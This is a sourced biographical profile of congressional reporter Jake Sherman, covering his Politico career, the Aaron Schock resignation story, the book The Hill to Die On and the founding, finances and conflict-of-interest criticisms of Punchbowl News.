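# Jake Sherman: Congressional Reporter and Co-founder of Punchbowl News

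## How did Jake Sherman rise at Politico?

Jake Sherman (born 1985) is an American journalist who covers the leaders of the US Congress. He and three partners started Punchbowl News, a Washington news company, in January 2021, and he is also a contributor to NBC News. Before starting Punchbowl, he spent eleven years at Politico, which covers national politics from Washington. He wrote its daily newsletter, Playbook, with his longtime writing partner Anna Palmer from 2016 to 2020. The two also wrote a bestselling book about Congress, *The Hill to Die On* (2019).

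### The leadership beat

Congress has 535 voting members, but its leadership, a few elected party leaders such as the Speaker of the House and the majority and minority leaders, decides what it votes on and when. A bill with wide support can fail because a leader never schedules the vote. A reporter who covers the leadership therefore spends less time on what a bill would do than on what the leaders intend and whether they have the votes. Much of the work is waiting in Capitol hallways, often outside the private meetings of all House members of one party (Republicans call theirs the Conference, Democrats the Caucus). In *Behind The Scene*, an interview with the music magazine Relix, Sherman described his subject as "the politics of policymaking" to distinguish it from both policy and politics in general.

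Most people who want this news every day have work or money that depends on it. Judy Hafner, a lobbyist and former congressional staffer, said in *Insiders* (2022), a Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) profile of Sherman's company, that she reads it to learn whether a bill is going to move and, if not, what is holding it up. She also follows bills that don't concern her clients, because floor time is limited and those bills can delay the ones that do. Congressional aides need the news too, because early word of a leader's plan gives their bosses time to object or bargain. Paul Kane, a Washington Post columnist, told CJR that much of what reporters now write inside the Capitol goes to trade associations, lobbyists and investors in New York, and often never reaches readers in Des Moines or Tallahassee. Robert Allbritton, the television owner who started Politico in 2007 with the journalists Jim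 VandeHei and John Harris, put the number of readers he most wanted at only about eight thousand.

Sherman had planned to write about sports. He worked on the sports desk of the Stamford Advocate, in Connecticut, while in high school, and covered sports in college. But when he took an internship at the Journal News, in the New York suburbs, the paper put him on its metro desk, and the jobs that followed were political. At George Washington University, where he majored in journalism and graduated in 2008, he was an editor of the student newspaper, The GW Hatchet. He later called it "the most important institution in my life" in an interview for *Press Pass*, a university profile (DiConsiglio, 2021). He then spent a year at Columbia Journalism School. His old Politico biography, preserved in Grabien's *Jake Sherman*, also lists work in the Washington bureaus of Newsweek, the Wall Street Journal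 and the Minneapolis Star Tribune. These stints were short, and CJR describes the one at the Wall Street Journal as an internship.

Sherman joined Politico in 2009, when its staff was still small and worked in a corner of a local television station's newsroom. He inherited the House leadership beat, which VandeHei had once covered. According to CJR, VandeHei warned him, "You need to be there all the time." Sherman took this literally and worked from the Periodical Press Gallery, a windowless room on the third floor of the Capitol, a couple of hundred feet from the House floor.

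The timing suited Sherman because Republicans won the House in 2010 and their new Speaker, John Boehner, could not count on his own members. Sherman recalled in a January 2021 interview with CJR that party leaders feared losing a bill whenever a talk-radio host such as Rush Limbaugh attacked it. When a Speaker doesn't command his party, a leadership reporter can't learn a vote's outcome from one office, and every wavering member is a possible source and story. Sherman says that he and John Bresnahan, Politico's veteran congressional reporter, wrote "every other day" that Boehner was weak.

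Palmer had started in Washington on a trade newsletter about lobbyists and was working at Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, when Sherman, already a friend, helped recruit her to Politico in 2011. She told CJR that he knew House Republicans and much of the leadership, while she knew the industries and how they tried to shape what Congress did. She called it the "inside-outside game". Companies eventually hear about a leader's plan for a tax bill that affects them, so reporters with sources in both places can learn of it from whichever side talks first, then check it with the other.

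### The Aaron Schock case

The best-known result of the partnership before Playbook was a story about Aaron Schock, a 33-year-old Illinois Republican with a large Instagram following and a talent for raising money. Other reporters had investigated him first. In early February 2015, the Washington Post described his House office, which a decorator had modeled on the television series *Downton Abbey*. Schock repaid the government $35,000 for the work, according to *What went wrong?*, a summary of the affair by the law firm Bricker Graydon. The Associated Press examined his property dealings with political donors. According to Illinois Public Media's account of the AP's findings, a shell company linked to Schock paid one donor $300,000 for a commercial building in Peoria, then took out a $600,000 mortgage on it from a bank run by other donors.

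Sherman and Palmer had their own source, an anonymous tipster who left a box containing Schock's personal calendars on Palmer's doorstep. Calendars are useful in an expenses story because a reporter can compare where a politician was on a given day with his bills. Someone was certainly trying to interest the press in Schock that month. On 17 February, the Illinois political site Capitol Fax ran the headline *Consulting firm quietly pushing Schock stories to reporters, DPI* (2015). Any link between that firm and the box is conjecture.

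By the end of February, Schock had asked his lawyers to audit his spending, and a watchdog group had filed an ethics complaint over private flights, the third complaint against him. The Office of Congressional Ethics, an outside panel that reviews complaints against House members, had opened an investigation.

Politico itself broke the next story, which was about Schock's mileage claims. Sherman and two colleagues used the Illinois Freedom of Information Act to obtain records on Schock's Chevrolet Tahoe. Rich Miller (2015), in *Aaron Schock Resigns His Seat*, reproduced the central passages on Capitol Fax, which he runs. Schock had bought the Tahoe in November 2009 from a dealership owned by a contributor, and it had 81,860 miles on the odometer when he transferred it to a dealer in 2014. Yet between January 2010 and the end of July 2014 he had billed for about 172,500 miles in his personal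 vehicle, with 123,131 charged to the federal government and 49,388 to his campaign account and political action committee.

Even if every mile on Schock's Tahoe had been for official or campaign business, the car could account for less than half the miles he claimed, leaving some 90,000 unexplained. State records showed no other vehicle in his name, and people familiar with his office told Politico that he drove only the Tahoe in those years. The argument rested on public documents, some of which Schock had signed, and did not rely on the anonymous box.

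Politico sent Representative Aaron Schock its questions on Monday, 16 March, and he announced his resignation the next day. The Washington Examiner, citing Politico, reported that the announcement came less than twelve hours after the questions. Sherman broke the news on Twitter, and Boehner had no warning of the resignation.

CJR credited Sherman and Palmer with helping to hasten Schock's downfall, which seems more accurate than the claim in Sherman's Politico biography that his reporting "resulted in the resignation". The timing is strong evidence that the mileage questions determined the day Schock quit. But an ethics inquiry was already under way, and the AP had published new findings about his property deals that same Tuesday. Schock himself blamed six weeks of constant questions. The Chicago Sun-Times' *From Downton to downfall*, a guide to the coverage, credited the Post, the AP and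 the Sun-Times itself alongside Politico.

A federal grand jury later indicted Schock on charges that included claiming reimbursement for 150,000 miles he had not travelled, the AP reported. The indictment also covered matters outside the Politico story, such as his resale of World Series tickets bought with campaign money. Sherman was evidently thinking of this case when he told CJR in 2021, "I've gotten a member of Congress indicted." The mileage charge partly supports that remark, but the remark omits the other reporters and how the case ended. In 2019 prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against Schock in return for repayments, and his campaign committee pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

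### Taking over Playbook

Mike Allen, Politico's chief White House correspondent, had begun Playbook in 2007 as a morning email to his bosses. By 2016 it had more than 100,000 subscribers and brought in roughly $3 million a year in advertising, according to TheWrap's *Politico Names Mike Allen's Replacements on Playbook*. Much of that was sponsorship, in which a company or trade group pays to place its message in a newsletter or put its name on an event. A week's sponsorship of Playbook started at $55,000. In January 2016 Allen announced that he would leave, and he later founded the news company Axios with VandeHei.

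Harris, then editor-in-chief, told his staff in June that the logic of choosing Sherman and Palmer had been obvious to him since the winter. Others remember it as more of a gamble. Allen was far better known, and he followed the presidency, a more glamorous subject than Congress. The pair made their case by arguing that Congress was the real seat of power in Washington and that Playbook should treat it as such. Carrie Budoff Brown, an incoming editor at the time, told CJR that nothing guaranteed their success but that she "knew they would die trying."

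Sherman and Palmer took over Playbook on 11 July 2016 with Daniel Lippman, who had helped Allen compile the newsletter since 2014 and knew its readers. Wang (2016) observed for Nieman Lab, a site about the news business, that their first edition looked much like the old one. Politico soon added colour photographs and let readers share single sections on social media. Sherman and Palmer toured political centres to ask subscribers what they wanted, and the most common request was for a fixed delivery time. The two began getting up at 4 a.m. so that Playbook would arrive before 8. They also planned to publish scoops (news that no other reporter yet had) as they got them, because a good one could no longer wait until morning. In March 2017 Politico added a second daily edition, and within a year of the handover the team also had a podcast and a busy programme of events.

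Luck helped the turn towards Congress. In 2017 and 2018 Republicans held the White House and both chambers, so Donald Trump's legislation depended heavily on the House Republicans whom Sherman had covered since 2009. He did not try to widen the newsletter's appeal. In a talk at Goldman Sachs, he called it "the ultimate insider newsletter" and said that people with no dealings in Washington might not understand large parts of it.

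In the pair's first year leading Playbook, CJR reported, subscriptions rose by 35 percent and the number of readers who opened the email every day rose by 10 percent. Sherman's speakers' bureau, Leading Authorities, gives larger figures on *Jake Sherman*, the page advertising him, where it says that Playbook "more than doubled in revenue and tripled its readership" under the pair's leadership between 2016 and 2020. When he left, Sherman also spoke of tripling the audience over four years.

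The two sets of figures can both be true. Subscriptions grew 35 percent in the first year, so they would have had to grow about 30 percent in each of the next three years to triple, which is slightly slower than their first-year pace. Daily opens grew 10 percent in the first year and would have had to grow about 40 percent a year after that. The bureau does not define "readership", so the claim is plausible if the word means subscribers, or the combined audience of the newsletters and podcast, but much less plausible if it means people who read Playbook each morning. The revenue claim has better support, since Politico took in around $20 million from Playbook advertising in 2021. However, that was the year after Sherman and Palmer left, and the total may include products that did not exist in 2016.

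### Friction and departure

Allbritton treated Politico's best-known writers the way a television station treats its presenters, paying them well and promoting them on the theory that the audience came for them. Sherman became a regular commentator on the cable channel MSNBC, and Palmer appeared on *Meet the Press*. When their contracts came up for renewal after two years, they had an agent at CAA, a leading talent agency. Several people familiar with the amount told CJR that their new salary was $400,000, more than double what fellow reporters earned and more than four times what some of them earned. Sherman and Palmer dispute the number but declined to give another.

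Colleagues came to resent the pair's conduct as well as their pay. The two did not answer emails from the newsroom, and they interviewed Trump for their book without telling their editors. They also insisted that Playbook stay focused on Congress even during the 2020 presidential campaigns. Allbritton called the arrangement "Playbook Island" and said that it "started rubbing people the wrong way". His account deserves some weight because he had backed the pair and profited from their success. He described Sherman as "super aggressive professionally" and said that some people could find this offensive.

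Sherman, however, told CJR a week after starting his new company that he "didn't feel any tension," although he allowed that writing a newsletter inherently involves some and that Politico was disappointed to lose him. He also pointed out that he had not worked in the newsroom. His desk was in the Capitol, near Bresnahan and the congressional reporters, to whom he remained close. That distance may explain how he missed, or could discount, the editors' complaints.

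He and Palmer announced in Playbook on 6 October 2020 that they would leave at the end of the year. "I'm 34 years old and I've been at one place practically my entire career," Sherman told Washingtonian in *Playbook Authors Anna Palmer and Jake Sherman Will Leave Politico* (2020). They said only that their next project would be a joint venture in Washington.

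## What does The Hill to Die On say about Congress, and how was it reported?

In April 2019, while still writing Playbook, Sherman and Palmer published *The Hill to Die On* with Crown, an imprint of Penguin Random House. The book covers the first two years of Donald Trump's first term.

In *The Inside Story of Trump's First 2 Years in Washington* (Bluey and Allen, 2019), an interview with the conservative news site The Daily Signal, Sherman said that someone approached him and Palmer at the beginning of 2017 about a book on Congress. The two had often discussed whether they could make such a book interesting. Sherman thought Congress was a better story than the White House, and that Trump's election improved it because Trump plainly did not intend to behave like an ordinary president. Their account begins on Election Day 2016 and ends with a government shutdown that ran into January 2019,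 which they had not planned for.

Sherman described how he and Palmer reported the book in Washington Week's *Discussing "The Hill to Die On" with Jake Sherman* (2019), a PBS interview. They met the main characters and their top aides every week, for hours at a time, and asked what they were thinking and whom they were talking to, rather than asking them to look back after the two years were over. A politician in the middle of a fight can't yet adjust his story to suit the result, though he can still use the interview to make himself look good.

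Sherman said the reporting took two and a half years, but he and Palmer wrote in the book that it took "roughly twenty-six months", which fits better with a start in early 2017. David Murphy quoted that line in Open Letters Review's *The Hill to Die On by Jake Sherman and Anna Palmer*.

The book and the newsletter drew on the same reporting in the Capitol. Sherman told The Daily Signal that he spent 12 to 14 hours a day there, so people got to know him when he didn't need anything from them. For the book, he also visited Ohio congressman Jim Jordan at home. He and Palmer interviewed Trump in the Oval Office and kept that interview from their editors.

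### Who has power, and why they use it

Sherman and Palmer tell the story through a handful of people in Congress rather than through Trump. The main ones are House Speaker Paul Ryan; his deputy, Kevin McCarthy; Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell; and Nancy Pelosi, who led the House Democrats. They also follow the Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-right House Republicans.

A main claim of *The Hill to Die On* is that Congress gained power in these years but was reluctant to use it. Sherman explained to The Daily Signal that it gained power because Trump didn't understand how Washington worked, which McConnell had told him directly. That left the leaders room to pursue their own aims. But they passed nothing to protect Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. Sherman gave a later example in *Reporters Say Members Of Congress Are 'Obsessed'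 With Getting Re-Elected*, on NPR's Fresh Air. When Congress refused Trump the money for a border wall, he declared a national emergency to take it from elsewhere in the budget. Sherman called this "a very dangerous precedent" because the next president could do the same.

The word "obsessed" in NPR's headline is Palmer's. She argued that members who opposed Trump on immigration were risking their seats, because he was popular with Republican voters and attacked Republicans who crossed him. Sherman concluded more broadly that politicians are there "to gain power, keep power and increase power", and that they act on the political conditions of the moment.

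Either motive can push members towards a president or away from him. When Trump wanted to return to health care in 2019, Republicans refused because they blamed that fight for the loss of the House. The motives therefore predict little about what a member will do unless one also knows what the member's voters want. Sherman supplied some of that information. Many of the House Republicans who survived the 2018 elections held strongly pro-Trump seats, and some told him that at home they couldn't be close enough to the president.

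House members owe dues to their party's House campaign committee. According to Murphy's summary of the book, members with leadership posts or seats on more important committees owe more. A politician who can raise a lot of money, as Pelosi could, therefore has an advantage inside Congress as well as in elections.

The Freedom Caucus got its power from having enough votes to defeat bills that Democrats also opposed. The conservatives who founded it in January 2015 felt that Republican leaders shut them out and compromised too readily with Democrats, according to Good Authority, a political science site. Jordan, one of the founders, compared it to a union in speaking to Sherman. A single House member can do little, but a bloc larger than the majority party's margin can deny the Speaker the votes to pass a bill. If a party has 240 of the 435 seats, for example, and the other party is united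 against a bill, 23 rebels are enough to defeat it. The group also used this leverage to press unrelated demands, and once withheld its votes from a farm bill to get its way on immigration. Sherman said that the members, 20 or 30 of them depending on the issue, had "veto power over anything that Paul Ryan wanted to do."

### Meadows, Ryan and the shutdown

The last fight of Ryan's career tested this veto. In December 2018, Trump still lacked the $5 billion he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, and Republican leaders had kept asking him to wait. Democrats were about to take over the House, so Mark Meadows, the North Carolina congressman who chaired the Freedom Caucus, saw the year-end spending bill as the last chance to get the money. McConnell wanted to pass a bill without it and keep the government open. Ryan was retiring within days and hoped to leave quietly.

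Ryan had never had much influence over Trump. At their first meeting, in May 2016, he brought slides about Medicare and the national debt. Trump replied, "I know that's your thing, but I think that's stupid," according to a passage reproduced in Oregon Catalyst's *The Hill to Die On*. Sherman told Fresh Air that after the 2016 election Ryan felt he had lost the argument about what his party stood for, and stayed on to keep the government "on the rails". His influence over the House had also weakened. Fortune (2018) quoted Democrat Gerald Connolly as saying that Ryan had been "missing in action much of the time" since he announced his retirement in April.

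Palmer recounted the revolt step by step in FRONTLINE's *Anna Palmer*, an interview for the PBS documentary series. On the evening the Senate was due to pass its bill, Ryan had the House Rules Committee, which prepares bills for the floor, ready to start work. Meadows was having dinner at the private Capitol Hill Club with Mick Mulvaney, Trump's budget director. Meadows was frustrated that the House was about to give in again. The talk spread from table to table, and more and more Republicans there decided they should fight. When the leaders heard, they cancelled the committee's meeting.

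The next day House Republicans held a closed party meeting in the Capitol basement. Ryan expected some dissent, but most members opposed the Senate bill. Trump phoned to ask whether there would be a problem, and Ryan stepped out and assured him there would not. Trump later spoke to Meadows, who told him the opposition was large. Palmer said Trump made this call, but The New Republic's *Looming government shutdown is the "last gasp" of the Freedom Caucus*, which relied on Politico's coverage at the time, reported that Meadows phoned Trump. They may have spoken more than once.

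Ryan chose not to put the Senate bill to a vote, although Palmer said it would have passed, mainly with Democratic votes, and Trump would have had to sign or veto it. The Freedom Caucus could block only what Ryan was unwilling to pass with Democrats, so Sherman's description of the group is too strong. A wish for re-election doesn't explain Ryan's choice either, since he was leaving Congress, and he had little power left to keep.

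Jordan had pressed Trump to force the shutdown. According to Sherman, he believed that a crisis would scramble people's incentives and that Pelosi could not hold out against a wall. But she did, and she refused to let Trump give his State of the Union address in the House while the shutdown lasted. Airport security checkpoints began to close. After more than a month, then the longest shutdown in American history, Trump reopened the government without the $5 billion. Palmer pointed out that the Freedom Caucus existed to stop its own leaders from passing things, whereas getting a wall meant passing something. The House had approved a bill with the money in December, but it stalled in the Senate, where it needed 60 votes, more than the Republicans had.

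### McConnell and the Kavanaugh nomination

McConnell had a clearer goal and, because he controlled the Senate's schedule, better means of reaching it. Palmer said that McConnell saw the federal courts as his legacy. Sherman explained that this was because control of Congress changes hands often, but judges serve for life. When the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, McConnell announced at once that the next president would fill the seat. Barack Obama's nominee, Merrick Garland, never got a hearing. (On Fresh Air, Sherman said that McConnell named Garland in that first statement, but Obama did not choose Garland until a month later.) Sherman considered this a huge gamble because Hillary Clinton was ahead in the polls. It succeeded when Trump won and gave the seat to Neil Gorsuch.

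Trump nominated Brett Kavanaugh for another Supreme Court seat in 2018. Christine Blasey Ford then testified that Kavanaugh had sexually assaulted her when they were in high school, which he denied. Republicans held 51 of the Senate's 100 seats, so they could lose very few votes. Sherman and Palmer report that McConnell found Ford trustworthy but also thought Kavanaugh was a good man, and that "losing this nomination had never been an option", according to the Washington Examiner's *McConnell called himself 'a rock star' after Kavanaugh confirmed to Supreme Court* (2019). When Trump had doubts about his party's commitment during the fight, McConnell told him that he was "stronger than mule piss", according to a New York Times report from the time cited in The Week's *Mitch McConnell*.

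The Senate confirmed Kavanaugh that October. McConnell told the authors that his approval, apparently among Republicans, then rose from 30 to 62 percent in a CNN poll. Many Republicans had heard radio hosts call him a villain. "I know it won't last," he said. "But for the moment, I'm a rock star." The episode supports Sherman's view of politicians better than the shutdown does. McConnell could believe an accuser was trustworthy and still press on because he had already decided what he wanted from the nomination.

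### Pelosi's return as Speaker

After Democrats won the House in November 2018, Pelosi wanted to be Speaker again, but some in her party refused to support her. The whole House elects the Speaker, and the winner needs a majority of the votes cast for named candidates. A few rebels could therefore threaten Pelosi the way the Freedom Caucus had threatened Ryan.

Trump told Sherman and Palmer that if Nancy Pelosi fell short of the votes for speaker, he planned to ask the Freedom Caucus to vote for her. Republicans had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to keep her out of the job. But Trump had found them too fussy about legislation, and he expected a Democratic House to send him bills he could sign or reject as he liked. He had known Pelosi since his days as a property developer and donor, and he envied her control of her members. Democrats had lousy policies, he said, "but they stick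 together." Pelosi won with Democratic votes, so it is unknown whether Meadows and Jordan would have gone along with the plan. Sherman took it as evidence that Trump demanded loyalty and did not return it.

Pelosi began by refusing to fund the wall, and her committee chairmen started investigating Trump. Sherman told The Daily Signal that the president had "vastly underestimated" how bad a Democratic House would be for him. Sherman admitted that he himself had been optimistic in 2016 about Trump making deals with Democrats. On Fresh Air he described Pelosi as the centre of gravity among House Democrats. Newer members such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez brought energy, he said, but Pelosi dismissed their Green New Deal and preferred measures that could pass the House.

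### Reception

Penguin Random House advertises the book as a New York Times bestseller, and The Daily Signal's interviewer called it one on 29 April 2019. It was not in the top five on the hardcover nonfiction list for 28 April, according to LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2019). A review in the trade magazine Publishers Weekly, *The Hill to Die On* (2019), praised a "brisk, evenhanded narrative" made from complicated legislative bargaining. Murphy also found the book even-handed and liked that the authors stated plain facts about Trump without taking a side.

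Curtis Schaeffer reviewed *The Hill to Die On* for Braver Angels, a group that tries to reduce hostility between the parties. He called the book a page-turner but complained that it "solely focuses on political leaders" and their fragile egos. It gave him no insight into voters and left him discouraged. Juliet Eilperin made a similar objection in the Washington Post. In extracts on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, she admired the authors' work ethic but found "voters' voices" missing. She thought the authors' roots in Washington kept them from capturing how Democrats had drawn on public dislike of Trump.

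Sherman said he wanted to show how Congress works and how deals get done or fail. For that purpose, focusing on leaders was sensible. Interviews with voters in Ohio would not have explained how Ryan lost control of his members in the basement or why he kept the Senate bill off the floor. However, the publisher's synopsis on the bookseller Blackwell's site also advertises "pitched battles across America in primaries" and a dissection of the 2018 elections, and readers who bought the book for those had more reason to complain.

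The authors' explanation of Congress also gives the objection some force. If members act as they do because they fear their voters, what those voters think is part of how Congress works. Sherman's account of these voters in the Washington Week interview came from Jordan, who said that people in his district saw neighbours drinking beer on the porch instead of working and wondered why Washington gave them money. This is good evidence of Jordan's beliefs, but much weaker evidence of his constituents' beliefs.

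The complaint about egos is less convincing. Murphy thought the leaders in the book had a coherent set of values, but he suspected that they came out better than Congress as a whole because the authors had relied on them so heavily as sources. That is a risk when reporters interview the same powerful people every week, but parts of the book are unflattering. The Guardian's reviewer saw in it "a House GOP encased in the amber of self-delusion", and Ryan, one of its central figures, ends his career by assuring the president that there will be no problem when most of his own members are in revolt.

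## Why did Sherman and his partners start Punchbowl News, and how does it make money?

Sherman and Palmer left Politico at the end of 2020, believing their readers would follow them. Sherman told CJR that people read political news out of habit and that his readers knew the pair would have something new every day. He also thought most news stories were too long and boring. Palmer said Playbook had come to them with "a lot of constraints" at a 2021 symposium covered in ISOJ's *New media outlet focused on Washington politics*.

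They also still thought, as they had when they pitched for Playbook, that most of the press underrated Congress. Sherman told Columbia Journalism Review in January 2021 that reporters tend to treat it as a stop on the way to the White House. A year later he told The Rebooting, a newsletter about the media business, that the presidency was "overrated in terms of power". His example was Build Back Better, Joe Biden's huge spending bill, which had stalled in Congress. The example supports his point about legislation, but less so about power in general, since Sherman himself had described how Trump declared an emergency to take the wall money that Congress had refused him.

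Palmer also argued that the timing was right. She told the symposium that Politico had arrived with Barack Obama and Axios with Trump, and that legislating would matter again under Biden. (Politico in fact started two years before Obama took office.) Democrats were about to govern with a tiny House majority, so a handful of members could stop a bill, and readers would need to know who they were.

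### Four founders and a million dollars

The pair considered Substack, which lets writers sell newsletters directly to readers, but it seemed too small. Late in 2020 Sherman had an exploratory call with Aryeh Bourkoff, a dealmaker at the investment bank LionTree, which had funded the sports site The Athletic. Sherman then phoned Palmer and told her he thought he had just raised them a million dollars.

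Sherman and Palmer then pitched the plan to Bresnahan in Sherman's backyard, meeting outside in a snowstorm because the pandemic was near its winter peak. Palmer would spend 95 percent of her time running the business as chief executive, and Sherman would spend 95 percent of his time breaking news. Bresnahan would be a "force multiplier" for the reporting in the Capitol. Rachel Schindler, who had worked at Politico and then on news products at Facebook, joined to run operations.

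A million dollars was a fraction of what it had cost to start Politico or Axios. Sherman said the small sum limited hiring at first, and the company began with only its four founders. He had also invited Robert Allbritton, Politico's owner, to invest.

"Punchbowl" is the Secret Service's code name for the Capitol. The company's first logo played on the name by showing an upturned Capitol dome full of party punch.

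Accounts differ on whether Punchbowl launched on 3 or 4 January 2021 because the founders, Bresnahan, Palmer and Sherman, sent emails on both days. In *Inaugural edition welcome to Punchbowl*, sent on the evening of Sunday, 3 January, they greeted the people who had signed up and commented on Nancy Pelosi's re-election as Speaker that day, but added, "This is not the first edition". The first edition went out on Monday morning, so 4 January is the better date.

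In the first edition, archived in *The Archive* on the company's site, Bresnahan, Palmer and Sherman promised to follow "the several dozen people who have power in Washington". They began with questions about Biden and the four party leaders in Congress. They said the morning email would always be free, but the midday and evening ones would be free only at first.

### 6 January

The founders' Sunday note also described unease among Republicans about a rally Trump was promoting for that Wednesday, when Congress would certify Biden's victory. "We just don't know what will happen outside," a senior House Republican told them.

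On Wednesday Sherman was in a third-floor hallway of the Capitol when he heard breaking glass, according to DiConsiglio. Rioters were coming through a door about 100 feet away. Sherman hurried to his desk in the Periodical Press Gallery and kept reporting with other journalists while people banged on the locked door. By 5 p.m. armed police had moved the reporters somewhere safer, and he left the building at 11.

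In *Capitol under Seige* (their spelling), Sherman and Bresnahan told subscribers that protesters had broken in through doors and windows. They learned of an armed standoff at the Capitol door from a Bloomberg reporter, through the pool system that journalists use to share what each of them can see.

Sherman also texted Mark Meadows, a main character in *The Hill to Die On* and by then Trump's chief of staff. According to AlterNet's *'I got no response'* (2021), Sherman wrote, "Do something for us. We are under siege in the capitol." Meadows did not answer.

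At the end of that week, Sherman told Columbia Journalism Review that the attack was like having people come into his home and break all his things. He also said subscriptions had already reached goals the founders had not expected to meet for many months. The attack probably helped subscriptions, but Sherman gave no numbers, and the founders already had a following from Playbook.

When House hearings on the attack opened in June 2022, Punchbowl told readers it would focus on "what's at stake for both parties" five months before the midterm elections. CJR cited this as a sign that the press had returned to its old habits. Sherman and Bresnahan can't have been indifferent, given where they had spent the afternoon of the attack. They had started a company to explain how events affect the people in power, and they covered even these hearings that way.

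### What sponsors and subscribers pay

Punchbowl charged $300 a year for its premium membership, which included the midday and evening editions and online briefings with the reporters. Palmer told the ISOJ symposium that subscriptions had passed $1 million within four months. CJR reported that by late 2021 at least 3,000 people had paid for membership and around 100,000 received the free version. Fees from 3,000 members would total $900,000, which fits the figure of about $1 million from subscriptions for the whole first year. Since subscriptions had reached that level within four months, most of those members must have joined early.

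Total revenue that year was about $10 million, according to an investor memo that Axios obtained. Most of the other $9 million came from event sponsorships and newsletter ads, bought by companies such as Facebook, Google, ExxonMobil and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. The $9 million is roughly $90 for every person on the free list.

Sponsors pay so much because Punchbowl's readers include members of Congress and their aides. Lobbyists once spent $50,000 or more on a full-page ad in the Washington Post to reach those people, along with hundreds of thousands of others who had no say in legislation. In the 1980s, Roll Call began selling lobbyists ads that reached only the smaller congressional audience, at first for as little as a few thousand dollars a page. Punchbowl offers advertisers much the same audience by email. The industry calls this corporate-affairs advertising, and The Rebooting's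 *Semafor's post-scale media formula* describes a crowded market in which Punchbowl competes with Politico, Axios and Puck.

Advertisers often use these ads to argue for or against legislation. In the first edition, Facebook twice called for new internet regulations. In March 2022, Punchbowl ran a message from the American Edge Project, which warned that some politicians were pushing laws that would "weaken American technology". Facebook had formed the group to oppose privacy and antitrust rules, but the newsletter didn't disclose this. CJR's reporter learned of the connection from a Washington Post investigation.

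Revenue roughly doubled in two years. Axios' *Punchbowl News expands website, eyes $20M in revenue* (2023) reported that the company expected to take in nearly $20 million in 2023. Punchbowl had 21 full-time employees and had held more than 40 events the year before. Ads and event sponsorship still brought in most of the money. The morning and evening newsletters often sold out of sponsorships, so the company built its new website partly to create more space to sell.

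Before the launch, Jim VandeHei predicted that Punchbowl would do best if it stayed small and focused on Capitol Hill. The founders did not entirely follow this advice. In 2022 they added coverage of financial services because, Palmer said, many readers wanted "Washington explained to Wall Street". They added technology in 2024, with two new reporters and the American Edge group as launch partner, according to Nieman Lab's *Punchbowl News is expanding into tech policy* (2024). They have since added defence. Each subject gives the company another set of sponsors and a more expensive subscription to sell.

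### The Electo deal and later figures

In December 2023 Punchbowl agreed to buy Electo Analytics, a start-up whose data helped customers follow and analyse legislation. The Deep Dive's *Punchbowl News, Valued at $100 Million, Acquires Data Startup*, which summarised a New York Times report, described a stock deal that valued Punchbowl at over $100 million. Because Punchbowl was paying with its own shares, the two companies had to agree on what those shares were worth, and no outside investor put in cash at that price.

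The valuation is still plausible, at about five times Punchbowl's revenue of $20 million that year. Axel Springer, a German publisher, paid a similar multiple for Politico in 2021, more than $1 billion for a company with $200 million in revenue. Semafor, a younger rival, got a higher multiple when it raised $30 million in cash at a valuation of $330 million. Axios' *Semafor raises $30M at a $330M valuation* (2026) put Semafor's 2025 revenue at roughly $40 million, about half of it from events.

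Axios reported that most of Punchbowl's revenue came from sponsors, and Palmer had already sold half of the advertising she was aiming for in 2024. Three months after the Axios report, The Deep Dive described Punchbowl as primarily focused on subscriptions, which may have been the ambition.

Electo offered a way to earn more from subscribers. PoliticoPro, Politico's specialist service for lobbyists, brings in more than Playbook's ads, which earn roughly $20 million a year. Punchbowl's founders had also heard from readers who paid thousands of dollars for data services they found confusing. They rebuilt Electo's product as The Portal, which combines news with bill texts, regulations and congressional directories. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) dates the announcement to 18 November 2024. The Portal's search tool, Enbloc AI, lets users ask questions in ordinary language. In Punchbowl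 News' *Introducing The Portal with Enbloc AI*, the founders gave the example of finding a lobbyist who has given $20,000 to Democrats and $15,000 to Republicans and has worked on a certain bill.

By December 2025 Punchbowl News was charging at least $350 a year for the basic membership and at least $1,200 for its finance or technology coverage. The most recent revenue figure, published in *Guest Lecture* in April 2025, is over $20 million a year (Sundberg, 2025). Because that figure is only a minimum, revenue may have grown a lot since 2023 or hardly at all. Sherman told Sundberg that the company had "nine or so" reporters. Palmer was still chief executive in March 2026, when she appeared on the podcast Inside Influence (2026).

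### The conflict-of-interest dispute

"Our readers are our sources, sometimes they are our sponsors," Palmer told the symposium. A lobbyist can read Punchbowl, leak to it and buy space in it. CJR reported in 2022 that Palmer managed the sale of ads and event partnerships and was also listed as an author of the newsletter on most days. A former colleague suggested that her byline kept potential advertisers from ignoring her calls. In May 2022, while CJR was working on its article, Punchbowl replaced the individual names with "Punchbowl News Staff". Reporters later began signing their own items, but Palmer signed none in Punchbowl News' *2026 begins* (2026), the 1 January edition.

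CJR's most detailed example was an event IBM sponsored at a food hall near the Capitol. Sherman and Palmer interviewed Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, about a bill with $52 billion in subsidies and incentives for making computer chips in the United States. They then invited Darío Gil, IBM's director of research, onto the stage, and Palmer asked him how urgent it was to pass the bill. Gil said the funding was incredibly important and praised a research hub in Albany, New York.

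IBM was a partner in that hub and had been lobbying Raimondo to put a multibillion-dollar national semiconductor centre in Albany rather than in Texas or Ohio. Nobody mentioned either fact on stage. The audience could see from the logo on the backdrop that IBM was the sponsor, but they couldn't tell that Gil was promoting the site his company wanted Raimondo to choose, while she and her staff were close by. Sherman and Palmer could have brought this out with one question. The event fell short of the promise in the founders' first edition that their events would not be "the typical corporate back-and-forth".

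In the other case, in December 2021, Punchbowl invited prominent lobbyists to join Sherman in a luxury skybox for a football game between Washington and the Dallas Cowboys. The guests included pharmaceutical representatives, oil executives and someone from the private equity firm Blackstone. The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, found that nearly all of the lobbyists represented firms that had lobbied on that year's biggest bills, including Build Back Better. The guests had not paid for their tickets, and CJR wrote that the outing "seemed an obvious ethical violation".

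That judgment needs some qualification, because journalists usually get into trouble for accepting gifts from the people they cover, and Punchbowl was the host at the game. But it was entertaining the kind of people who buy its sponsorships. The following spring, Blackstone co-sponsored a party at Punchbowl's new headquarters, a townhouse that Sherman and Palmer had bought for $3 million. Under the founders' division of work, Palmer was responsible for entertaining clients, and Sherman was supposed to report on the bills that his guests were trying to change.

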